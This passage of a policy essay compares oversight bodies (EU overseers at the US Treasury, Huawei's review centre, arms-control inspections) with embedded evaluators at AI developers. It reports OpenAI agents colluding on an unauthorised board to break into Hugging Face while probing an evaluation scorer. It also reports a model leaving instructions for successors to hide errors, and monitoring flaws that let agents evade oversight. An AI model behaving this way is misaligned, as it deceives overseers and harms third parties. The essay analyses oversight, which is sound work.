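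The April announcement does not mention the panel. Field reports in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead* that it no longer exists, and Willison infers the same from the new wording. They are probably right, since fixed dates leave the panel little to decide. Microsoft and OpenAI avoided the need for verification by no longer making payments depend on a fact they could not agree how to establish. This works for dividing revenue, but a government cannot use fixed dates to find out whether a foreign model is dangerous.

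### European overseers at the US Treasury

The Terrorist Finance Tracking Program has given outsiders a much stronger position inside another government's operation. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury began demanding records from SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. Newspapers revealed the programme in 2006. SWIFT later stopped keeping US copies of messages between European banks, so the Treasury needed the European Union's agreement to continue receiving them. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010, and a second, with stronger safeguards, took effect that August.

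Before a US Treasury analyst can trace payments by someone suspected of financing an attack, the Treasury must get the data from SWIFT. It sends SWIFT a request describing the categories of data it needs and why, and sends a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol checks whether the request is necessary and as narrow as possible. If Europol approves it, SWIFT must deliver the data in bulk, because SWIFT does not pick out individual suspects.

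The analyst then searches the stored data for the suspect's name or account number, for example. The analyst must record the evidence linking the suspect to terrorism, and the agreement forbids data mining, meaning open-ended searches for suspicious patterns. Independent overseers can examine the search as it happens or afterwards. SWIFT appoints some of them, and the European Commission appoints others with American consent and security clearances. Overseers can ask for more justification if they find it weak, and can block the search if it appears to break the rules. They have all three powers, at least over searches within the programme.

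European and American officials review the arrangement together every few years, and the Commission publishes a report. The second joint review counted almost 32,000 searches over 20 months, and the third almost 23,000 over the 17 months to February 2014, or about 1,340 a month. The overseers questioned some searches and blocked a very small share, typically because the search terms were too broad. Readers can't tell from these totals whether the share is small because analysts write careful justifications, knowing someone will read them, or because the overseers are lenient.

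Europol's check was weaker at the start. Its data protection supervisors inspected the first requests in late 2010 and found them almost identical and too vague for Europol to judge whether they met the agreement's terms. Europol had approved them anyway, although it had the power to stop a transfer. American officials had supplied some further information orally, which left the supervisors little to examine.

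The overseers also cannot see what happens outside the programme. In 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden claimed that the US National Security Agency had secretly accessed SWIFT's data by another route. The European Parliament called for the agreement's suspension. The Commission asked the US government for an explanation, received written assurances and concluded that it had no evidence of a breach. An overseer in the Treasury could not have confirmed or ruled out the alleged access, because it would not have appeared among the programme's searches.

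A ministry that uses a supplier's AI model could borrow part of this design by requiring staff to record a reason for each sensitive request, as the Treasury's analysts do for each search, and letting a cleared overseer read the reasons. Giving the overseer the power to block requests would be harder, because a military operation often cannot wait for an explanation the way a search of old bank records usually can.

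### The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre

Britain's arrangement with the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei gave reviewers deep access to its technology but little direct power over how it was used. British operators had installed Huawei equipment in their networks, and the government worried that attackers could use deliberate or accidental flaws in it to spy on or disrupt communications. In 2010, Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where staff with British security clearances could examine its products and source code.

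Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff. In 2013, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee criticised this as self-policing. The government gave the intelligence agency GCHQ a larger role in senior appointments and set up an oversight board in 2014, but it did not take over the centre. A senior British cyber security official chaired the board, and a Huawei executive served as deputy chair alongside members from government and the telecommunications industry. Outside auditors checked each year whether the centre was operating independently of Huawei's headquarters.

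The board's early reports were fairly reassuring, but in 2018 it said it could give only "limited assurance" that the risks to national security were under control. In 2019 it was harsher, reporting that the centre had found serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering and that Huawei had made no material progress on the problems raised the year before. In the software for one 4G base station, reviewers found 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Old versions can contain publicly known flaws, and with so many copies an engineer can easily fix one and miss another.

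Britain's National Cyber Security Centre attributed the defects to poor engineering, not to interference by the Chinese state, and the board did not accuse Huawei of planting back doors. Attackers can exploit accidental flaws too, so the finding only partly reassured operators.

A more basic problem was that the reviewers could not be sure they were reading the right code. A build process turns source code into the program that runs on the equipment. Reviewers can check that the two match by building the source code themselves and comparing the result with the program Huawei shipped. Huawei's build process was too complicated and poorly controlled for the centre to do this reliably, and some of its tools could produce different output from the same source. The centre might therefore examine one version thoroughly while British networks ran another. Reviewers of AI systems have the same difficulty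 confirming that the model they tested is the one in use.

Huawei promised to spend $2 billion on improving its engineering, but in 2019 the board had still not seen a plan that gave it confidence in the result. The board could report this to the government's national security adviser, but had no authority to make Huawei rewrite its software or an operator remove equipment.

In July 2020 the British government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of that year and to remove all of it by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was American sanctions, which would have forced Huawei to replace familiar components with ones British experts thought they could not adequately assess. The board's findings had made the weaknesses public but had not led to a ban in the two years before the sanctions.

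### Who appointed, who paid and what an objection could do

| Body | Who appointed the members | Who paid | When review came | Force of an objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment Safety Board | Apparently the two companies | Presumably the two companies | Before release by design; afterwards in India | Unclear; did not stop the India test |
| AGI panel | Not announced | Not announced | After a declaration, before it affected the contract | Would have blocked those effects; no known use |
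| Treasury overseers | The European Commission, with US consent; SWIFT appointed others | The agreement does not specify | During or after each search | Could block a search |
| Huawei centre and its board | Huawei employed the staff, with GCHQ involved in senior posts; the government led the board | Huawei paid for the centre | Before and after equipment entered networks | Advice to government and operators |

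Overseers seem able to stay independent of a company that funds them. Huawei funded the centre that documented its failings in embarrassing detail. The government-led board controlled the annual report, and Huawei had good reason to keep paying because it wanted to stay in the British market. The independence of evaluators embedded at AI developers may likewise depend more on who can publish their findings than on who pays them.

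The timing of a review matters because reviewers can't prevent harm that has already happened. The Deployment Safety Board approved the India test after Microsoft had run it, too late for a refusal to protect the people who had taken part. An overseer can prevent an intrusion by blocking a search of bank records before the analyst reads the results.

### Do such bodies lend approval without control?

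Critics worry that joint bodies make an operation look supervised without constraining it. A company can point to its safety board, and a government can tell its public that foreign overseers are watching. The reviewers may also become reluctant to challenge people they work with every day, especially if they could lose their access for objecting.

The Deployment Safety Board gives this criticism the most support. In 2023, after the India test had bypassed the board, Microsoft described it to the British government as a comprehensive review before release. Kokotajlo told Roose that OpenAI's safety protocols, including the board, rarely seemed to slow anything down. He had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly, so he was not a neutral witness, but Microsoft confirmed the central facts of his example. The board may have delayed or changed other releases, but it publishes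 no decisions, so outsiders have little reason to credit it with doing so.

The criticism does not fit the Huawei centre well. The centre had little control, but its board openly withheld the approval Huawei wanted. Huawei could still cite the centre as proof of its own openness, and it benefited from the centre while the reports were favourable. Once the board could publish unfavourable reports, the centre also became a risk for Huawei.

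The Treasury's overseers have real control, but over less than the public might assume. They can stop an individual search, but the bulk transfer that makes the search possible depends on Europol, and any secret access by another agency would be outside the control of both. A government that relied on similar overseers to supervise a foreign AI deployment would need to establish that all the important uses passed through the system they could see.

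## Independent reviewers working inside a developer

The European overseers at the US Treasury represented the other party to the agreement. AI developers are reluctant to give a rival's staff that kind of position, but in 2026 some began admitting embedded evaluators from organisations that belong to neither side. These reviewers (OpenAI calls them embedded assessors) stay for days or months and see material the developer would not send outside.

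A developer can show a third party safety evidence that it would withhold from a rival because much of that evidence is also commercially valuable. Suppose Anthropic wants to know whether OpenAI's agents try to evade monitoring. The best evidence is in OpenAI's training records, but these also show how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason not to give them to a competitor, and it did not share such records even when the two companies tested each other's models in 2025. A reviewer who doesn't build competing models can read the records and publish only the conclusion. The same arrangement may suit a government that lacks the staff or legal power to inspect the records itself. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from a research nonprofit, adds that placing reviewers inside a developer can give them deeper access under stronger security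 controls.

The developers still worry about leaks. Reuters reported in October that the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. If the second measure applied to whole organisations, it would make the reviews less useful to rivals and governments, because a reviewer who has seen two companies' monitoring systems can tell which is worse.

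### The September pledges and the White House Accord

Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. They would have access similar to an employee's, and could observe training, speak with staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would match this by giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed a few days later that they should have "editorial independence".

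The two pledges made the arrangement reciprocal only in that each company could open its records knowing that its main competitor had promised to do the same. Neither gained a right to inspect the other, choose the other's reviewers or read those reviewers' unpublished findings, so Anthropic will learn about OpenAI only what the public learns. The pledges were also public statements rather than a contract. If one company admits reviewers on much narrower terms than it promised, the other can complain or narrow its own terms, but it cannot force the first to keep its promise.

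On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the developer time to fix a problem before the assessor discloses it. The delay is sensible for a flaw that someone could exploit, but it also means that the first public account of a problem may come with an assurance that it has been fixed.

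A week later, on 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia met Donald Trump and signed a weaker government counterpart to the pledges, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In one of its four safety measures, the companies promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR. The accord is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding". It doesn't specify how the reviews should work, so a company could claim to have complied after hiring a friendly firm to read its safety policies for a week.

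### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had already hosted outside reviewers by then. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it let two staff members of METR, which takes no fees from AI companies, and one researcher from Redwood Research investigate on site. The investigators had expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They told OpenAI about gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, so a two-day investigation would have left them with a poorer record for their report.

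In its report of 26 August, METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. An outsider could hardly have inferred this motive from Hugging Face's server logs, which would record the agents' actions on its systems but not their reasoning.

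Three people reading for eight hours a day on all six days would have had about seven seconds for each message or file, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, their report describes these agents as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote afterwards that the agents' analyses often missed key details and were often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. He also said that the field lacks good methods for understanding what many AI agents are doing when they work together. The report's counts are probably more reliable than its account of the aims of the agents under investigation, because a program can do the counting, while working out aims requires someone to interpret the messages.

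OpenAI removed non-public information from the published report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. Reuters reported that they also admitted considering, when deciding what to write, edit and redact, the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. OpenAI did not have to threaten anyone to benefit from this, because the reviewers wanted future reviews to happen and a harsh report might have made them less likely.

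One reassuring claim about the incident, from OpenAI itself, is that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the setup used for the public ChatGPT. Customers would care about this figure most, but they can't reproduce it without the internal model.

### Flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system

The clearest case so far of an embedded review leading to changes took place the same summer. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

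The reviewers found several new vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and another could have let OpenAI's coding agents exceed their restrictions. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, and that the findings had helped it strengthen the system. METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. Because OpenAI accepted the findings, it is fairly certain that the problems were real, but the only evidence of how well OpenAI fixed them is its own statement.

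The review's findings apply to OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding that monitoring during the review. The public summary came out on 22 October, ten weeks after the review ended, so a government reading it would have learned more about the problems in July than about the monitoring in use by October.

OpenAI received a full 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers had no independent right to disclose that it had done so. This is worse for readers than visible redactions, which at least let them know that evidence is missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in later reviews.

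### Anthropic's choice of Faculty

In mid-September, Anthropic named a very different kind of reviewer for its first embedded evaluation, the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, and Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

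The choice drew criticism because Accenture already did business with Anthropic. The two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, and Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies. If Faculty found Claude dangerous to run inside a company, it would be criticising a product that another part of its firm helps to sell. NPR noted that the companies' press releases did not mention the potential conflict of interest. Accenture referred NPR to those releases, and Anthropic did not respond.

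Evaluators had set out their own minimum conditions in an open letter that month: independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. They also argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the laboratory it assesses, a condition Accenture seems plainly to fail. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. Some of the evaluators who wrote it would presumably like the work that went to Accenture, but their objection is standard in auditing and doesn't depend on who makes it.

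Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports, which makes independence and transparency critical. At the time of Reuters' October report, Anthropic was still working out what the evaluators could see and how they would report. If the published terms let Faculty publish unfavorable findings without asking Anthropic, they will matter more than the choice of firm.

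A nonprofit that refuses the developer's money is more independent than one that accepts it, but still not fully independent. Rumman Chowdhury, a US science envoy for AI under Joe Biden who now runs the company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for privileged access, even if no one says so. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

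### Negotiations over editorial control

The September promises about publication left the contract terms unsettled. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Another said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

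Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, however, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the reviewers learned how its models work. That right is hard to reconcile with Amodei's phrase "without editorial control". The public also has the least reason to assume that new reviewers are independent.

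OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. These terms are better than those of the summer monitoring review, and much closer to what OpenAI had promised.

A developer that may redact only trade secrets can still remove the most important part of a report. Suppose reviewers find that a training method taught a model to hide its mistakes. The method may be a valuable secret, but without a description of it, another developer cannot tell whether its own models have the same problem. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this kind of overlap between trade secrets and findings leads to arguments and redactions. Reuters had also seen an evaluation contract that barred the evaluator from publishing confidential information without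 the laboratory's consent.

METR assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under a different arrangement. METR was not paid, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. The summary covers only whether the model could speed up AI research and explicitly excludes whether it behaves as its developers intend. A reader who knew only that METR had evaluated the model could easily assume the work was broader.

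### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that analyses the internal workings of models). The table draws on OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors' announcements and press reports.

| Assessor | Question | Length and staff | Access | Interviews | Publication |
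|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and would anyone notice? | Four months; six people | Agreed code, training data, training runs and intermediate versions of models | Employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Did OpenAI's tests and monitors miss bad behaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run? | First of two planned assessments | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | As the evaluation requires, under OpenAI's general terms | Findings, subject to redaction |
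| Transluce | Do OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating? | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the staff | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | None listed in its terms | One report, subject to redaction; nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside models as they train, and how can OpenAI correct it? | Embedded interpretability researchers | Internal models and training runs, through Goodfire's platform | Works for OpenAI's researchers | Some findings; OpenAI's staff are the main audience |

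METR has the most freedom to follow its own judgement. Within the chosen run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, METR can set its priorities and change its experiments as it learns more. This freedom matters because the assessment is meant to find failures OpenAI did not think to look for. But OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. The second assessment will test whether OpenAI's monitoring can recognise such behaviour. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reported that its scope was still under discussion.

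Apollo's questions cover more stages of a model's development and use. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will examine whether training encourages models to subvert controls, whether tests can bring out this behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether reasoning related to it would be detectable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI had already published findings of such behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol, which began during training to leave instructions telling its future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users.

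Goodfire's role is closer to that of a specialist contractor. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes reviews that test a developer's claims from outside work that adds to the developer's own expertise or capacity. Most of what Goodfire will do seems to be the second kind. This work may make OpenAI's models safer, but a rival or government should not count it as an independent audit. Goodfire may also have a conflict of interest. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be worth more on its own.

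### Redactions, attestations and what reviewers may disclose

OpenAI can limit what the public learns at two stages. First, it can withhold material from the reviewers. It may withhold material from Apollo for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because sharing it is technically infeasible, but it has agreed not to hide data merely because they are unfavourable. Second, it can ask for redactions before publication, including redactions of the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo might therefore publish its conclusion that training encouraged a model to deceive its overseers, but have to leave out the transcripts it based that conclusion on.

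The promise not to suppress unfavourable material will be hard to enforce, because a damaging document can also contain a real secret. Transluce's agreement at least lets it take disputes to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also go to the committee directly.

A separate rule covers what reviewers learn in conversation. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a monitor stopped working for a weekend and nobody noticed. Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word alone. It can look for independent evidence, such as a gap in the monitor's logs, and publish what it finds. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI for a company attestation, a formal statement confirming the fact. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

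There is a reasonable case for attestation, since engineers can be mistaken and a remark over lunch may reveal a secret unrelated to safety. A signed statement is also better evidence than an anonymous remark, because a false one would embarrass OpenAI. But the rule lets the company control the kind of evidence most likely to contradict its documents. Readers will know that OpenAI refused to confirm something, but may not know what.

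For that reason, the right to describe the limits of a review may be the most valuable of the November terms. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. Transluce promises in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. A government reading such a report could see where to ask its own questions. If OpenAI had declined to provide transcripts from one month, for example, the European Commission might request them under the AI Act.

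Transluce's staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about such models. This restriction is much more serious than ordinary redaction. The public report will cover released models, which outsiders can already test to some extent. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, so someone outside OpenAI's management will see them. A rival won't see them, and a government would need a legal means of obtaining them.

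### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Many safety researchers think the November agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the assessors has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff talk to one another. She considers interviews important because employees can tell reviewers what they are missing.

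Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo, it has to involve the company before having a substantive conversation. This seems to be the weakest part of the agreement. An employee with a complaint about management is unlikely to raise it if management will hear about the conversation first. The surveys that revealed pressure on Boeing's safety staff would have been much less informative if Boeing had picked the respondents.

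The assessors want more access than they got. Transluce says its terms are not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. METR wrote in October that independent experimenters would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo argues that a truly independent evaluation needs all the relevant data, logs and documents, even where a developer would prefer to hide unfavourable information. In the same article, John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, gives an example of why training data matter. If a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, the reason may be that its developer trained it to pass that test, and a reviewer can establish this only by looking at the training data.

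OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can seek formal statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. This is probably true, and it is much more than evaluators had when they could only send prompts to a finished model. A narrow question can also be easier to answer well in six weeks than a broad one. But the access is still not employee-like, and OpenAI could have described its plans more modestly in September.

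Mowshowitz takes a similar view. He welcomes the agreements, which nobody forced OpenAI to make, and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. But he notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He thinks this looks like a retreat from that pledge, but he hopes the pilots will lead to something closer to it.

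The dispute became more bitter because OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees in October. They later said they feared the company was backing away from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. When OpenAI announced the November terms, he wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access, and called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly.

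In its statement to the broadcaster, OpenAI defended the assessors' terms but gave no reason for the dismissals. Korbak's account is good evidence of what someone who had worked with outside reviewers thought those reviewers needed, but it does not establish that OpenAI dismissed him or his colleagues for saying so. Whatever the reason, an employee deciding whether to speak candidly to an assessor may well remember that a previous contact for outside reviewers lost his job.

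The agreements are also shorter than GovAI recommends. GovAI wants continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter on the monitoring of internal agents, those agents' permissions, and the alignment of models. Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks are too short to show whether a company keeps its safeguards when a deadline approaches. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. According to Infobae, Transluce plans to study how OpenAI uses its test results to decide whether a model is ready for release.

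## On-site inspection between rival states

OpenAI's embedded evaluators work there by invitation, on terms OpenAI can narrow. Some rival governments have gone further and signed treaties that give each other's inspectors a right of entry. Under a 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

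No two states are known to inspect each other's AI developers or data centres on site. The dialogue that the American and Chinese governments agreed to in September 2026 does not provide for inspections, and the published plans for AI inspection are still proposals. The best evidence on how such inspections might work comes from arms control and from an American regulator's inspections of accounting firms in China and Hong Kong.

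### The steps of an inspection

An inspection starts with a declaration by the party being inspected. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 to 2026, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and required it to declare where its missiles and bombers were. By February 2018 the two countries had sent each other more than 14,700 notifications about their weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. Inspectors need these declarations because finding four warheads on a missile means little unless the owner has declared how many the missile carries.

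The inspecting side then selects a site. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. The earlier START I treaty limited warhead inspections to two a year at any one base, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A limit like this stops one side from using inspections to disrupt the same base repeatedly.

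The host gets only short notice and has to stop moving weapons at the chosen base. When the inspectors arrive, they pick one missile and count its warheads. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains that this should deter either side from loading a missile with more warheads than it declared. The host may cover each warhead so that inspectors can count them without learning how they are built.

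The cover is a simple example of managed access, meaning rules that let a host hide unrelated secrets while showing what the inspector needs. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has much more detailed rules for challenge inspections, which one member can request when it suspects another of cheating. The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It can also let inspectors into only some buildings, which they choose at random. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

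Inspectors can examine only a sample, so their chance of catching a violation depends on how widespread the cheating is. Suppose a fraction f of one side's missiles carry too many warheads, and the other side inspects ten a year at random. The chance of finding at least one violation is roughly 1 − (1 − f)¹⁰. If one missile in ten is over the limit, the chance is about 65% in a year and 88% over two years. If only one in a hundred is, the chance is less than 10% a year. Sampling suits large nuclear arsenals because a few extra warheads would hardly change the balance between them.

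Finally, the inspectors write a report, and the two sides try to settle any disagreement. Under New START, disagreements went to a Bilateral Consultative Commission, which had to meet at least twice a year but had no power to impose an answer.

### New START's record

The United States and Russia used nearly all of their inspection rights under New START. Each conducted all 18 inspections it was allowed in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). By February 2018 the two countries had conducted 252, the maximum for both over seven years. They often followed each other's inspections with their own within days. Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's acting head of arms control, told reporters that the Americans would announce an inspection about a day after Russia did, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

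New START's inspection quota was smaller than START I's 28 a year, but each inspection covered more. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out that one visit to a base with deployed weapons could provide information that had previously required two. Russia also had fewer sites to inspect by then.

The arrangement broke down over access. Both countries agreed to halt inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia rejected American efforts to restart them in 2022. That August it formally barred American inspectors, complaining that its own inspectors did not have equal access. In November it called off a meeting of the consultative commission, the body meant to resolve such complaints. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The treaty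 expired on 5 February 2026, and the United States has since proposed talks with several countries on a replacement.

After the inspections stopped, the United States could no longer verify the number of deployed Russian warheads precisely, but the State Department still judged that Russia was probably under the limit at the end of 2022, as Air & Space Forces Magazine (2023) reported. The United States had satellites and more than a decade of earlier data to draw on. If a government lost access to a foreign AI developer, its knowledge would probably go out of date much sooner, because a developer can replace its best model within months.

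### International inspectors and the unused challenge

Some treaties give inspections to an international body. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), created in 1957, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities. Governments declare their nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with what is there. They also use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. They can wipe surfaces with a cloth and send it to a laboratory, which may find traces of undeclared nuclear work.

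IAEA safeguards mainly bind countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept some inspections voluntarily but exclude their weapons programmes. The IAEA is therefore a weaker precedent for inspecting American or Chinese military AI than one might expect from its long record.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, has about 100 inspectors. According to the American Chemical Society, by June 2014 it had conducted over 5,500 inspections in more than 80 countries, including visits to over 2,000 industrial sites. These were routine, cooperative inspections to confirm what members had declared.

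The convention's challenge inspections are for sites that a member may be hiding. The host has no right to refuse one, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. After the team arrives, the host may take up to 108 hours to let the inspectors into the site, though they can watch the exits while they wait.

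The power to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention is strong on paper, but no member used it in the convention's first 24 years, and no request seems to have followed since. The OPCW held a practice inspection in the United States in 2001. Members have had occasion to request a real one. In the convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations and Cuba accused the United States, but neither accuser asked for an inspection. After a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, an American-led coalition bombed three sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead.

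Governments probably hesitate to request an inspection because the request is a public accusation and may reveal how they learned about the site. If inspectors find nothing, the accused country can claim innocence even if it moved the evidence in time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that members tend not to accuse a suspected country that has a powerful ally.

### What 33 treaties have in common

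Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked for broader patterns in a database of arms control agreements at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. They analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, as part of a two-day research event in April 2026. They sorted the inspectors by whether they worked for the parties, an organisation set up by the treaty or an existing organisation.

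In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Institutions carried out the inspections 4.9% of the time, compared with 47.4% in treaties among several countries. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think an institution is easier to run when hundreds of pairs of countries would otherwise have to inspect each other, and that a country finds it harder to dismiss its findings as political.

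They also found that only two-country treaties protected a government's own surveillance. These treaties contained all ten clauses against interfering with satellites and similar systems, and all seven bans on concealment. Finally, they found that institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties.

The sample is small. If the percentages count mechanisms, they are consistent with 3 of 61 in two-country treaties and 18 of 38 in the others, so a few unusual treaties could change them noticeably. Several mechanisms can also come from the same treaty, so the 99 are not fully independent cases. More importantly, counting mechanisms does not show whether they worked. A challenge inspection that nobody has requested can count as much as a New START inspection that both sides used every year.

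Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge other limits when they apply the results to AI. The nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an AI inspector has to judge what a system can do as well as whether it is present. International inspectors earn roughly $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000–3 million. Inspectors could still use the chemical convention's 1997 procedures in 2026, but procedures for AI would need continual revision because the technology changes so quickly.

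### How American inspectors got into Chinese audit files

More recently, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has had success inspecting financial audits in China. Congress created the board in 2002 to oversee the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Its inspectors read an audit firm's working papers, which contain the evidence behind the firm's opinion on a company's accounts. They can do this in more than 50 jurisdictions, but China and Hong Kong obstructed them for over a decade.

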